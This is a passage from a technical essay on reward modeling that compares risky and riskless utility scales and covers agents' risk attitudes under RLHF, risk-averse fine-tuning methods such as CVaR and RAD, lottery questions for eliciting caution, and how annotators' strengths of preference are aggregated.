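More recent experiments with real rewards give less support to the idea of a single scale. Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019), in *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, had 60 people choose between bundles of drinks and snacks, such as four boxes of milk and four chocolates or one box and seven chocolates, and also between gambles over these goods. When utility under risk was fitted with probability weighting, its curvature did not correlate significantly with the curvature fitted to the same person's riskless choices (the correlations were 0.18 for gains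 and 0.12 for losses).

However, this is weak evidence about v, because choices between sure bundles reveal only a ranking, as in the example of bread and wine. Wakker's 2022 reply, *Transforming Ordinal Riskless Utility into Cardinal Risky Utility* (listed in *Papers & Books by Peter P. Wakker*), points to this issue in its title.

In *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys*, Bujold, Seak and colleagues (2021) gave two monkeys choices between amounts of blackcurrant juice. For the risky scale, they found the sure amount each monkey treated as equal to a 50–50 gamble. For the riskless scale, they offered two sure amounts differing by at most 0.06 ml and counted how often the monkey took the larger one. Allowing for probability weighting brought the two scales closer, but a significant difference remained in both animals. The riskless scale was nearly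 straight and the risky one was S-shaped.

The riskless scale here, like Bradley–Terry rewards, may reflect how easy a choice is rather than how much the difference matters, so a mismatch with u is not surprising.

Andreoni and Sprenger reject prospect theory's probability weighting based on their own experiment. They instead favor a model in which people like certainty itself, with one utility function for sure outcomes and another for gambles. But when Bleichrodt and colleagues tried two models of this type on their data, neither fitted as well as prospect theory.

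### Is weighting a mistake?

Even if weighting explains the medical rater's whole gap, it isn't obvious which number a chatbot acting for the rater should use for B.

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) treat probability weighting and loss aversion as biases. Ideally, an analyst would discuss inconsistent answers with the person and resolve them. Where that is impossible, they propose using prospect theory to remove the biases from people's answers, then using the corrected utilities in expected utility calculations. If weighting is the only bias, the corrected u(B) is about 0.61, so v would be a good guide to decisions under risk.

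The chatbot would then attempt a full answer when the chance of A is 70%, although the rater has said that 70% is not enough. To justify overriding the rater, we would need some reason to think they would agree on reflection. We could check by describing the same choice as a policy for 1,000 patients, in which either about 700 get correct answers and 300 get harmful ones, or all 1,000 get vague answers. If the rater now accepts the gamble, they may have been misjudging the 70%, but if they still refuse, they probably have some other objection to the risk.

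The philosopher Lara Buchak defends that kind of refusal in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In Buchak's theory, a gamble between x and a worse outcome y is worth

u(y) + r(p)(u(x) − u(y)).

This is the prospect theory formula rearranged, with r in place of w, but r means something different. The person correctly believes that the probability is p, and r describes how much they care about improving the better possibilities compared with securing the worst one. Buchak argues that beliefs and utilities don't determine how much weight to give each, so reasonable people can differ.

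For example, let r(p) = p² and let the rater's u equal v. A 70% chance of A is worth 0.49, less than B's 0.6, and the rater takes the gamble only when the chance of A is above about 77%. Such a rater violates the independence axiom, as Allais's subjects did. They may also turn down free information before making a decision. Buchak accepts this consequence, but critics count it against the theory.

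Buchak's defense suits some weighting functions better than others. With r(p) = p², every chance of the better outcome short of certainty counts for less than its probability, so the function is consistently cautious. Tversky and Kahneman's function gives small chances extra weight. A rater who followed it would give up a sure answer worth 0.2 for a gamble with a 12% chance of A and an 88% chance of harm. That choice is hard to defend as caution, so part of ordinary weighting may be a mistake even if part of it is a reasonable attitude to risk.

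If r is a reasonable attitude to risk, an agent that averages v can choose badly even when v is the correct score for every answer. Adjusting the scores only partly fixes this. With r(p) = p², we could raise B's score to 0.77 and that of D, the reply that only tells the patient to see a doctor, from 0.35 to 0.59. An agent that averages these scores would make the same choices as the rater between either answer and any gamble on A and C. But it would give up B for a gamble between A and D with a 45% chance of A, while the rater would require a 62% chance.

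## What risks would an agent trained on margin labels take, and could a few lottery questions correct them?

Suppose that margin labels measure differences, that a developer converts them into numbers correctly, and that the reward model learns the rater's value function v exactly. If training then raises the average reward, the agent has a relative risk attitude of zero. In the medical example, training would favor a policy that gives the correct answer A 70% of the time and the harmful answer C otherwise (average value 0.70) over one that gives the vague answer B (value 0.60). The rater prefers B because its risk utility for them is 0.80.

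Better measurements of v would not change this. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that the best choice between a safe but mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic depends on how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. It also depends on f, which converts v into risk utility.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce A on one occasion and C on another. Training can remove this risk if the model can tell the two answers apart. Always giving A maximizes the average of both v and u, so f makes no difference here. But f does matter when the model doesn't know whether its full answer is right.

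Training also averages reward over prompts. One chatbot might answer every medical question correctly 70% of the time and harmfully the other 30%. Another might always answer 70% of the questions correctly and always answer the rest harmfully. Both have an average reward of 0.70 and give about 300 harmful answers per 1,000.

Over 1,000 patients, independent attempts at a full answer will almost certainly produce about 700 correct answers, but whether the risk still matters depends on what the attitude to risk applies to. Suppose that values add up across patients and that the developer applies the rater's constant relative risk attitude, k = 1.9, to the total. Each attempt is then as good as a sure answer worth 0.48. With an exponential f, these sure values add up over independent gambles, so 1,000 attempts are still worse than 1,000 vague answers. If the same k applies to the average over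 the 1,000 patients, the developer is almost neutral about the risk for each one, and would need only a little over a 60% chance of A to attempt a full answer.

Neither calculation covers a shared error, such as a wrong dose that the chatbot repeats to everyone who asks. Such an error turns the separate attempts into one gamble with 1,000 times as much at stake.

A third kind of uncertainty is about what happens after an agent acts. A coding agent may run a command that repairs a database or destroys it, depending on facts the agent can't see. Even an agent that always chose the same command would face this risk.

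### When the label already includes the risk

The label for such an action depends on when the rater gives it. Suppose the command has a 70% chance of a result as good as A and a 30% chance of one as bad as C. A rater who judges it beforehand has to weigh both possibilities. The medical rater would find it as good as a sure outcome worth 0.48, so coherent labels would put it at 0.48 instead of 0.70, a deduction of 0.22 for risk.

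A developer who mistakes 0.48 for the average of v and deducts another 0.22 has deducted twice for the same uncertainty, and gets about 0.25. The agent would then choose a safe outcome worth 0.35 over the command, although the rater prefers the command. Applying f to the label is still correct, because f(0.48) is 0.70, the command's risk utility.

A rater who sees only a command's result judges the command by that result, so a reckless command that happens to work gets the highest rating. Developers therefore need to record what raters knew when they gave each label.

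Written answers raise the same problem when the rater can't check them. The label then depends partly on the rater's guess about whether the answer is wrong, and the model may have better information. Raters could instead label answers whose accuracy they know, with training or the agent supplying the probabilities.

### Training choices that change the attitude

Developers often transform rewards before using them. If r equals v and training maximizes the average of g(r) for an increasing function g, the agent's relative risk attitude is −g″/g′. Choosing g = f reproduces the rater's attitude. Other choices produce attitudes that nobody may have intended. Here σ is the logistic function:

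| What training averages | Relative risk attitude, per unit of reward | Resulting behavior |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | Neutral everywhere |
| log σ(r) | σ(r) | Nearly neutral among poor responses, cautious among good ones |
| σ(r) | 2σ(r) − 1 | Bold among poor responses, cautious among good ones |

None of these affects which of two sure responses has the higher reward, so the usual accuracy tests can't detect them. A cap on the reward also removes any reason to take risks for gains above it. A floor is more dangerous because all outcomes below it count the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer a serious error to a catastrophe.

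Another common precaution is to train several reward models and subtract a penalty where they disagree. This makes the agent averse to the developer's uncertainty about the reward, which is different from the rater's aversion to bad outcomes. For example, if the penalty is twice the standard deviation across the models, and they score B at 0.60 ± 0.02 and an unusual answer at 0.80 ± 0.15, the penalized scores are 0.56 and 0.50. The agent then avoids the unusual answer even though it involves no gamble. If the models agree closely about A and C, the 70% attempt still scores close to 0.70 and beats B.

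Penalizing the variance of the outcomes matches the rater's attitude much more closely. For small risks, an exponential f is roughly equivalent to subtracting k/2 times the variance of v from its mean. For the 70% attempt, this gives 0.70 − 0.95 × 0.21 = 0.50, compared with the exact value of 0.48.

RLHF also penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is

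π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of response y. Whitfill and Slocum treat the penalty as a limit on which models are feasible. On that view it leaves the agent's attitude to outcomes unchanged but restricts how far the agent can act on it.

For example, suppose the starting model attempts a full answer half the time and gives B otherwise, each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, and β is 0.1. Training on v raises the attempt rate to 73%. Training on u lowers it to 27%, so about 8% of patients still get a harmful answer. The rater would want no attempts, so even a perfect correction to the reward can leave the agent taking unwanted risks.

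### Training for the worst cases

Recent experiments change the objective instead of the rewards. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model on the worst responses it samples for each prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a single model with an adjustable level of caution.

Both methods use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes, which is the ordinary average when α is 1. If α is 0.5, the worst half of the 70% attempt consists of 30 percentage points of C and 20 of A, so it scores 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In general, a gamble with a chance p of A scores 1 − (1 − p)/α, or 0 if that is negative. The rater's answer of 80% for B corresponds to α = 0.5, so a single lottery question could set α.

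It would not make CVaR match the rater's other choices, though:

| Value of the sure answer | Chance of A demanded, exponential f with k = 1.9 | Chance of A demanded, CVaR with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 37% | 60% |
| 0.35 | 57% | 68% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 90% |

CVaR also ignores everything outside the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.5, it rates a coin flip between A and C no higher than C for certain. At α = 0.1, it rates even a 90% chance of A no higher than certain harm. Few patients would agree. An exponential f avoids this because it counts every increase in the chance of A as an improvement.

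Liu and colleagues trained their main model, which has only 70 million parameters, with α set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, then tested it at values in between. Higher scores are better in this selection of their results:

| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive film reviews, worst 20% | Positive film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
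| Trained only for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Starting model, given α in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The adjustable model did about as well as models trained separately for each level. On the film reviews, the more cautious model, trained for the worst 10%, did worse on the broader measure, but these scores varied by roughly 0.25 between training runs. On harmlessness, the more cautious model did better on both measures.

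This kind of caution is limited because the risk measure includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 0.2, a response that training has made ten times as likely loses 0.46, so B's 0.60 would count as 0.14. A response can therefore rank among the worst cases without being bad for anyone.

More seriously, the method computes CVaR separately for each prompt and then takes a plain average over prompts, so it would not correct a model that confidently repeats its mistakes. At α = 0.5, the chatbot that answers every question correctly 70% of the time scores 0.4. The chatbot that always answers the same 70% of questions correctly and the rest harmfully scores 0.7, because its answers to any one prompt never vary. It scores higher than a chatbot that always gives B, although it harms 30% of patients.

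*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by pooling prompts and responses. Its method, RAD, scores harmfulness with a separate cost model, ranks all the costs a policy produces, and compares them rank by rank with the starting model's costs. A developer can give more weight to the higher ranks. One option in the paper gives rank q a weight of 2q, where q runs from 0 for the lowest cost to 1 for the highest. In a choice between A and C, a chance p of A then counts as p², as in the earlier example of Buchak's theory.

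They tested several weightings on a three-billion-parameter model. The cost model itself classified 93% of responses as safe under Safe RLHF, a method that limits only the average cost. The figure was 92% with equal weights, 94% with weights of 2q and 97% with all the weight on the worst cases. This last version had lower costs than Safe RLHF in the worst cases but a higher average cost, and the reward model scored its responses as less helpful. A risk-averse developer might accept that tradeoff.

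On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts from outside the training data, an AI judge found that version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, with ties in the rest. The results varied by 7 or 8 points between training runs, so the difference is not a clear improvement.

RAD's constraint also counts only the ranks where costs fall, so a policy could meet it by greatly improving mild cases while the worst cases got worse. Chittepu and colleagues say that such reversals usually shrink towards zero during training. The cost model also learns from comparisons alone, using the Bradley–Terry model, so the outputs it gives the highest costs may not be the most harmful.

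"Risk" can also refer to a model drifting from its starting point, rather than to outcomes. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce this risk and measures the drift word by word. Its loss has the form −log σ(Δ − δ), where δ compares the drift on the two responses. δ sits where a margin term would, but it doesn't measure how much better one response is or what gambles a rater would accept.

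In all of these methods, the researchers or users choose the degree of caution. They don't estimate it from raters' choices between gambles.

### Combining many labels with a few lottery questions

A developer could use margin labels to estimate v and lottery questions to estimate f. Dyer and Sarin proposed a similar split for decisions that draw on several experts. They would ask the experts only for value functions and take the relative risk attitude from the decision maker or from a consensus of the group. Each expert may have a different attitude to risk, and combining their risk utilities would mix those attitudes. For a medical chatbot, clinicians could grade the answers and patients could say which risks are acceptable.

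Training would then average f(v) instead of v. The rewards become 0 for C, 0.57 for D (the reply that only tells the patient to see a doctor), 0.80 for B and 1 for A. On prompts where the chatbot's attempts succeed 70% of the time, attempting earns 0.70 on average, while B earns 0.80. Ordinary training therefore favors B, whether the failures come from random sampling or from consistent mistakes that the model can't recognize.

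If the relative risk attitude is constant, one lottery question determines k. But a small change in the answer changes k considerably:

| Chance of A the rater demands in place of B | Implied k | Predicted demand in place of D (value 0.35) | Predicted demand in place of an answer worth 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.4 | 51% | 89% |
| 80% | 1.9 | 57% | 92% |
| 85% | 2.6 | 64% | 94% |

The predictions vary less than k does. Without correction, the agent would demand only 35% in place of D and 80% in place of the answer worth 0.80. The predictions in all three rows are much closer to the rater's attitude, so even a rough answer to one question is useful if f is exponential.

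Imprecise labels can distort k as much as an imprecise lottery answer can. In the MACBETH example, verbal grades allowed B's value to lie anywhere from 0.50 to 0.67. With the rater's lottery answer fixed at 80%, k would be 2.8 at the low end of that range and 1.3 at the high end. B's own risk utility would still be 0.80, because the lottery question measures it directly. Any error in k would affect the developer's predictions of the rater's attitude to other answers.

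D is a better answer to ask about than B, because predicted demands change faster with k for answers in the lower middle of the scale. A five-point error in the rater's reply about D would leave k between about 1.5 and 2.4.

A second question can test whether f is exponential. For a sure answer worth 0.20, the exponential function predicts a demand of 37%, the earlier power function 50% and CVaR 60%. A sure answer worth 0.80 is less useful for this test, because all three rules predict demands of 90% to 92%.

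The earlier cautions about measuring f still apply. The lottery questions should involve the same kind of harm as the decisions they are meant to guide, and some should compare two gambles. Using one k for many prompts also requires a common unit of value.

### How many questions is "a few"?

People don't always give the same answer twice. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people repeat their choices between gambles about 75–85% of the time. They assume that a person adds a random error to each gamble's expected utility, which gives

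P(W chosen over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(EU(W) − EU(Y))/s)),

where s is the size of the error. This is the Bradley–Terry model with expected utilities in place of rewards. Their method estimates u and s together by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose the medical rater's s is 0.05. The expected utilities of B and the 70% gamble are 0.80 and 0.70, so the rater chooses B 88% of the time. The rater repeats the previous choice 79% of the time, which is within the range that Chen and Liu cite. If the developer asks only about gambles close to the rater's point of indifference, the standard error of u(B) after n choices is about 2s/√n. Sixteen choices would give a 95% margin of about five points, the same range as in the table. With four choices, the margin would be ten points, and k could lie anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.4.

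This is optimistic because it assumes the developer already knows s and roughly where the rater is indifferent. But it suggests that one or two dozen choices might be enough to estimate k for one rater. Pooling answers from many raters would mean fewer questions for each, but it would hide differences between them.

Measuring u without margin labels takes far more questions. Chen and Liu show that their estimation error is roughly proportional to √(N/K), where N is the number of outcomes and K is the number of questions. With thousands of possible responses, N would be very large. The hybrid design uses the labels to measure the differences between responses, so the lottery questions have to determine only one or two numbers.

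Chen and Liu tested their method on a simulated person choosing between gambles over 50 amounts of money, with up to 5,000 questions. Their estimates improved steadily when they estimated s along with u, but hardly at all when they fixed s at a wrong value. With an s of 10 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, the simulated person chose almost at random, and would pick the best outcome over the worst only 52% of the time even if both were certain. The number of questions needed in the simulation is therefore a poor guide to the number real raters would have to answer.

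Some sets of questions leave parts of the scale undetermined, however often the developer repeats them. For example, comparing B with mixtures of A and C reveals nothing about D unless the developer already knows v and the form of f. Chen and Liu got better estimates from fewer questions by assuming that u is concave, meaning that the person is risk averse in the ordinary sense. A developer should be wary of assuming that f is concave too, since most of the farmers in Smidts's study were relatively risk seeking.

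The experiments described so far that measured both scales used outcomes such as potato prices, travel times and sums of money, not AI responses. Whitfill and Slocum's 25,000 prices do concern AI responses, but they are for improvements that a person would receive for certain.

Researchers could test this directly by asking the same raters to grade every pair among several answers to a prompt and then choose between lotteries over those answers. They could fit k to some of the choices and check whether f(v) predicts the others better than v alone. They could also compare f(v) with a risk utility fitted directly to the lottery choices, which would show how much accuracy the developer loses by relying mainly on labels.

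## Can a group decide by adding strengths of preference?

Most reward models learn from many annotators, who may disagree about which answer is better and by how much. One way to settle disagreements is to add up the annotators' strengths of preference, so that one strong preference can outweigh several weak ones. The sum can use the annotators' values v or their risk utilities u, and the group's decision can depend on which is used.

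### Adding values

Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Group Preference Aggregation Rules Based on Strength of Preference*, developed a theory of the first kind of sum. Each member has a value function, measured by difference comparisons without any lotteries. The group, or whoever decides for it, also judges which changes are larger improvements overall, and a group value function V represents those judgments. The additive rule is

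V = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₙvₙ,

where λᵢ is the weight of member i. It fits only if an improvement for one member matters equally to the group however well the others fare. This is difference independence again, with people in place of attributes.

A group that cares about equality may reject that condition. *Cardinal Preference Aggregation Rules for the Case of Certainty* (Dyer and Sarin, 1978) also covers multiplicative rules, which for two members add a term λλ₁λ₂v₁v₂. If λ is positive, the group prefers having both members halfway up their scales to having one at the top and the other at the bottom.

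Harvey (1999), in *Aggregation of individuals' preference intensities into social preference intensity*, derives the additive rule differently, by requiring the group to respect any comparison of improvements on which its members agree. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, proves a variant that assumes that if two changes are equally large improvements for every member, they are equally large improvements for the group.

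The condition means that the change in V depends only on how much each member gains or loses. Let G(g₁, g₂) be the change in V when two members gain g₁ and g₂. If a second change follows, with gains h₁ and h₂, the two changes must add up:

G(g₁ + h₁, g₂ + h₂) = G(g₁, g₂) + G(h₁, h₂).

Weighted sums are the only continuous functions that do this. The weights are positive if the group also prefers any outcome that some members prefer and none opposes. The proof requires a set of outcomes in which any level of value for one member can occur with any level for another.

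*A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey's Aggregation Theorem* (Suzuki, 2019) criticizes Harvey for assuming that the value functions exist, and derives them from the five axioms of Krantz and colleagues. Suzuki then raises the objection that these axioms also fit ratios. The group's score would then be a weighted product instead of a sum, but it would rank outcomes in the same order.

### Adding risk utilities

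Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's risk utility is a weighted sum of its members' risk utilities if two conditions hold. The members and the group must all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which means they rank lotteries by expected utility, and the group must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is.

The two sums can differ. Suppose two raters judge three new answers to a question on which tastes vary. Answer A is long and technical, C is a single line, and B is in between. Rater 1 likes detail and has the same scores as the medical rater. Rater 2 likes brevity and is relatively risk neutral.

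| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, value | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rater 2, value | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| **Sum of values** | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Rater 1, risk utility | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rater 2, risk utility | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| **Sum of risk utilities** | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

B comes last on one sum and first on the other. It gains 0.2 because rater 1 would want good odds before giving it up for a gamble between A and C, but choosing among these answers involves no gamble. This makes u a strange scale for the choice, unless Harsanyi was right that risk-based utility already measures how much outcomes matter to people.

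Changing the weights does not remove the conflict. Suppose rater 1's weight is 1 and rater 2's weight is w. On values, B beats A only if w is above 1.33 and beats C only if w is below 0.86, so B can never come first. On risk utilities, B comes first whenever w is between 0.67 and 1.14.

The group may still want B as a compromise, and the multiplicative rule can select it using values alone. With equal weights, and V set to 1 when both raters are at the top of their scales, B wins once λ is above about 1.4. The group then chooses B because it cares about equality, not because rater 1 dislikes gambling.

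### What the group may do about risk

A sum of values ranks only sure outcomes. To choose between gambles, the group also needs its own function to convert V into a risk utility, just as f converts v into u for one person. But members don't have to answer lottery questions or agree about probabilities. Disagreement about probabilities is a serious problem for Harsanyi's approach. Suzuki cites a theorem by Broome that a group can't both satisfy the axioms and respect its members' unanimous preferences unless the members agree on the probability of every event.

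A drawback of choosing a separate attitude to risk is that the group can overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose both raters are relatively risk neutral, but the group applies a relative risk attitude of k = 1.9 to their average value. The first gamble gives both raters their best outcome with a 55% chance and both their worst otherwise. In the second, a coin flip decides which rater gets their best outcome and which gets their worst. Each rater prefers the first gamble, by 0.55 to 0.50. The group prefers the second, by 0.72 to 0.55, because the raters' average value is 0.5 however the coin lands.

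Harsanyi's condition prevents this. It also means that when a gamble affects only one member, the group must accept it exactly when that member would. Hosoya thinks this requirement is too strong, because people acting for others should often be more careful than they are for themselves. That caution seems reasonable for some shared dangers but is harder to defend when every member wants the gamble.

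Dyer and Sarin point out that attitudes to risk and equality are easy to confuse here. If the first gamble's chance were 50%, a group that still preferred that gamble might want its members to fare equally, or it might just be relatively risk prone. The group's choices between sure outcomes can help separate these explanations. A group with no concern for equality would be indifferent between putting one member at the top and the other at the bottom, and putting both halfway.

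A group usually can't add both its members' strengths of preference and their risk utilities. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Dyer and Sarin show that if the group's strength-of-preference function V and its risk utility are both weighted sums, every member must be relatively risk neutral. If both are multiplicative, members may be relatively risk averse or relatively risk prone, but they must all be the same.

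Hosoya reaches the same conclusion about sums by combining Harsanyi's theorem with the variant of Harvey's theorem. Suppose one member's value for x dollars is x and their risk utility is √x. Going from $0 to $1, from $1 to $4 and from $4 to $9 each adds 1 to their risk utility. If the group adds risk utilities, a loss to another member that exactly offsets the first step also offsets each of the other two. But the steps add 1, 3 and 5 to the member's value, so if the group adds values, the same loss can't exactly offset each of them.

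Hosoya blames Harsanyi's condition, but the proof isn't specific to it. Hosoya notes that the same argument would work for any two kinds of utility. The theorem also doesn't apply to the example of A, B and C, because the proof needs outcomes that put both raters at the top of their scales, and no single answer does that.

### Finding a common unit

Neither kind of sum determines how much weight each rater should get. If we double all of rater 2's values, they describe rater 2 equally well, but C becomes the clear winner with 2 points, against 1.2 for B and 1 for A. Risk utilities can be rescaled in the same way. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains that a theorem like Harsanyi's can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility is given a meaning that preferences over lotteries don't supply.

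According to Dyer and Sarin, using values makes comparisons between people easier. That is plausible, because whoever compares two people's gains can ignore how those people feel about gambling. But whoever makes the comparison still needs some basis for it.

**Equal ranges.** In the table, each rater's worst answer scores 0 and their best scores 1. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive this scaling for risk utilities from axioms that include treating everyone alike. They show that the worst and best can be chosen from either the options currently available or all conceivable options, depending on which axiom is relaxed.

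The choice of which outcomes set the ranges can change the group's decision. In an example from Pearce, four children each get 1,001 toys under plan x and 1,000 under plan y, while a fifth child dies under x and recovers under y. If only x and y set the ranges, every child's preference counts as 1 and x wins by four to one. If the ranges also include outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy counts for almost nothing and y wins. Preference datasets usually contain two responses per prompt, so equal ranges within each prompt would reduce every preference to a single vote, regardless of its strength.

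Adding a bad answer that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose rater 1 finds a new answer D as far below C as C is below A, and rater 2 finds D just as bad as A. Rater 1's values become 1 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D. The sums are now 1 for A, 1.1 for B and 1.5 for C, although neither rater has changed their mind about those three.

Another method, **equal variance**, rescales everyone's scores to have the same spread. In the original example, the standard deviation is 0.41 for rater 1's values and 0.42 for rater 2's. Rescaling therefore gives rater 2 slightly less weight and breaks the tie in favor of A, but this small difference in spread is a poor reason to prefer A. Rescaling also gives a rater who grades at random as much spread as a careful one.

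*Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, by Chichilnisky, proves that with finitely many options, no rule that treats people alike can both be continuous and respect unanimity. In our example, a small change in one rater's value can make the group's ranking jump. If rater 2's value for B were 0.40, all three answers would tie. At 0.41 B would be best, and at 0.39 it would be worst.

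**Agreement.** People can also negotiate the weights. Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions With Multiple Criteria*, consider two people whose risk utilities for $500 are 0.50 and 0.75, on a scale from $0 to $1,000. If they agree on a joint utility of 0.55, the first person's weight must be 0.8 and the second's 0.2. These weights also determine the joint utility of every other amount. For $200, where their individual utilities are 0.20 and 0.40, the joint utility must be 0.24.

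The resulting exchange rates can be chained, like those between currencies. If two of Ann's units equal one of Bob's, and three of Bob's equal one of Carla's, then six of Ann's equal one of Carla's. A group of n people therefore needs only n − 1 agreements, though that is still a lot of negotiations for thousands of annotators. The agreed rates are also compromises, which a stubborn negotiator could shift in their own favor.

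### What a shared label establishes

Margin labels may not avoid these problems, even though every annotator uses the same words. If rater 1 calls A "significantly better" than C and rater 2 calls C "significantly better" than A, the two labels cancel out. But the labels show only that each rater put the difference in their own top category, and the two categories may not cover the same strengths of preference.

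How much this matters depends on what the raters are judging. If they are all estimating the same thing, such as how accurate an answer is, a developer can compare their grades on the same pairs and calibrate the grades. Detailed instructions, like those for HelpSteer2-Preference, also help. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* identifies the corresponding assumption in RLHF, that combining the verdicts of annotators who disagree recovers a true signal.

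If the raters are reporting their own preferences, rater 1 and rater 2 can both be right, and there may be no single true signal to recover. Calibration would make their grades equally strong on average, which is another version of equal variance. For some of their data, Whitfill and Slocum used a reference improvement that counts as 1 for everybody. This fixes a unit for each person, but it works as a common unit only if the improvement matters equally to everyone.

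A developer can still decide to count everyone's "significantly better" equally. This is a defensible rule of fairness, like one person, one vote, but it doesn't measure how much each person cares.

### Pooling labels in one reward model

Even if the grades did share a unit, most training losses would not add them. Suppose one annotator says that A is significantly better than C (grade 3), and two say that C is slightly better than A (grade 1 each). The grades add up to 3 for A and 2 for C. If each verdict is a separate training example, these are the gaps that minimize the losses described earlier:

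| Loss | Reward of A minus reward of C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | −0.7 |
| Margin term of 1, 2 or 3 | −1.0 |
| Soft labels | −0.4 |
| Weights of 1, 2 or 3 | +0.4 |

Only the weighted loss favors A. For a single pair, the gap that minimizes this loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the two sides' total grades, so it always favors the side with the larger total. The margin term moves the result further from the sum than the ordinary loss does, because it requires a wider gap for the two mild verdicts as well as the strong one.

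Averaging the grades before training can lose the strong preference entirely. The rules for HelpSteer2-Preference would discard this pair because its three grades span more than two points. If a third annotator also mildly preferred C, the rules would keep the three matching grades, drop the strong one and label C slightly better. Dropping the strong grade is sensible if it was a mistake, but not if that annotator cared more.

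Without grades, the common unit comes from an assumption about noise. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which each annotator has their own utility for each response, plus random noise of the same size for everyone, and the reward model fits the average win rate. An annotator who is merely more consistent appears to have stronger preferences, and even the strongest preference counts for at most one full vote.

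*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares the result of pooled training with the one that would maximize total welfare. At the pooled solution, the welfare effects of small changes in the influence of each annotator and prompt cancel out on average, but each effect would have to be zero for total welfare to be at its maximum. So giving some annotators' data slightly more influence could still raise total welfare.

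*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify a reward that adds up users' utilities. That theorem applies to risk utilities, whereas margin labels on sure responses give values at best. A developer who adds up margin labels is following Harvey instead, and still has to choose the group's attitude to risk. Training on the average of the summed reward makes the group neutral by default towards risks to total value, whatever its members' own attitudes to risk.
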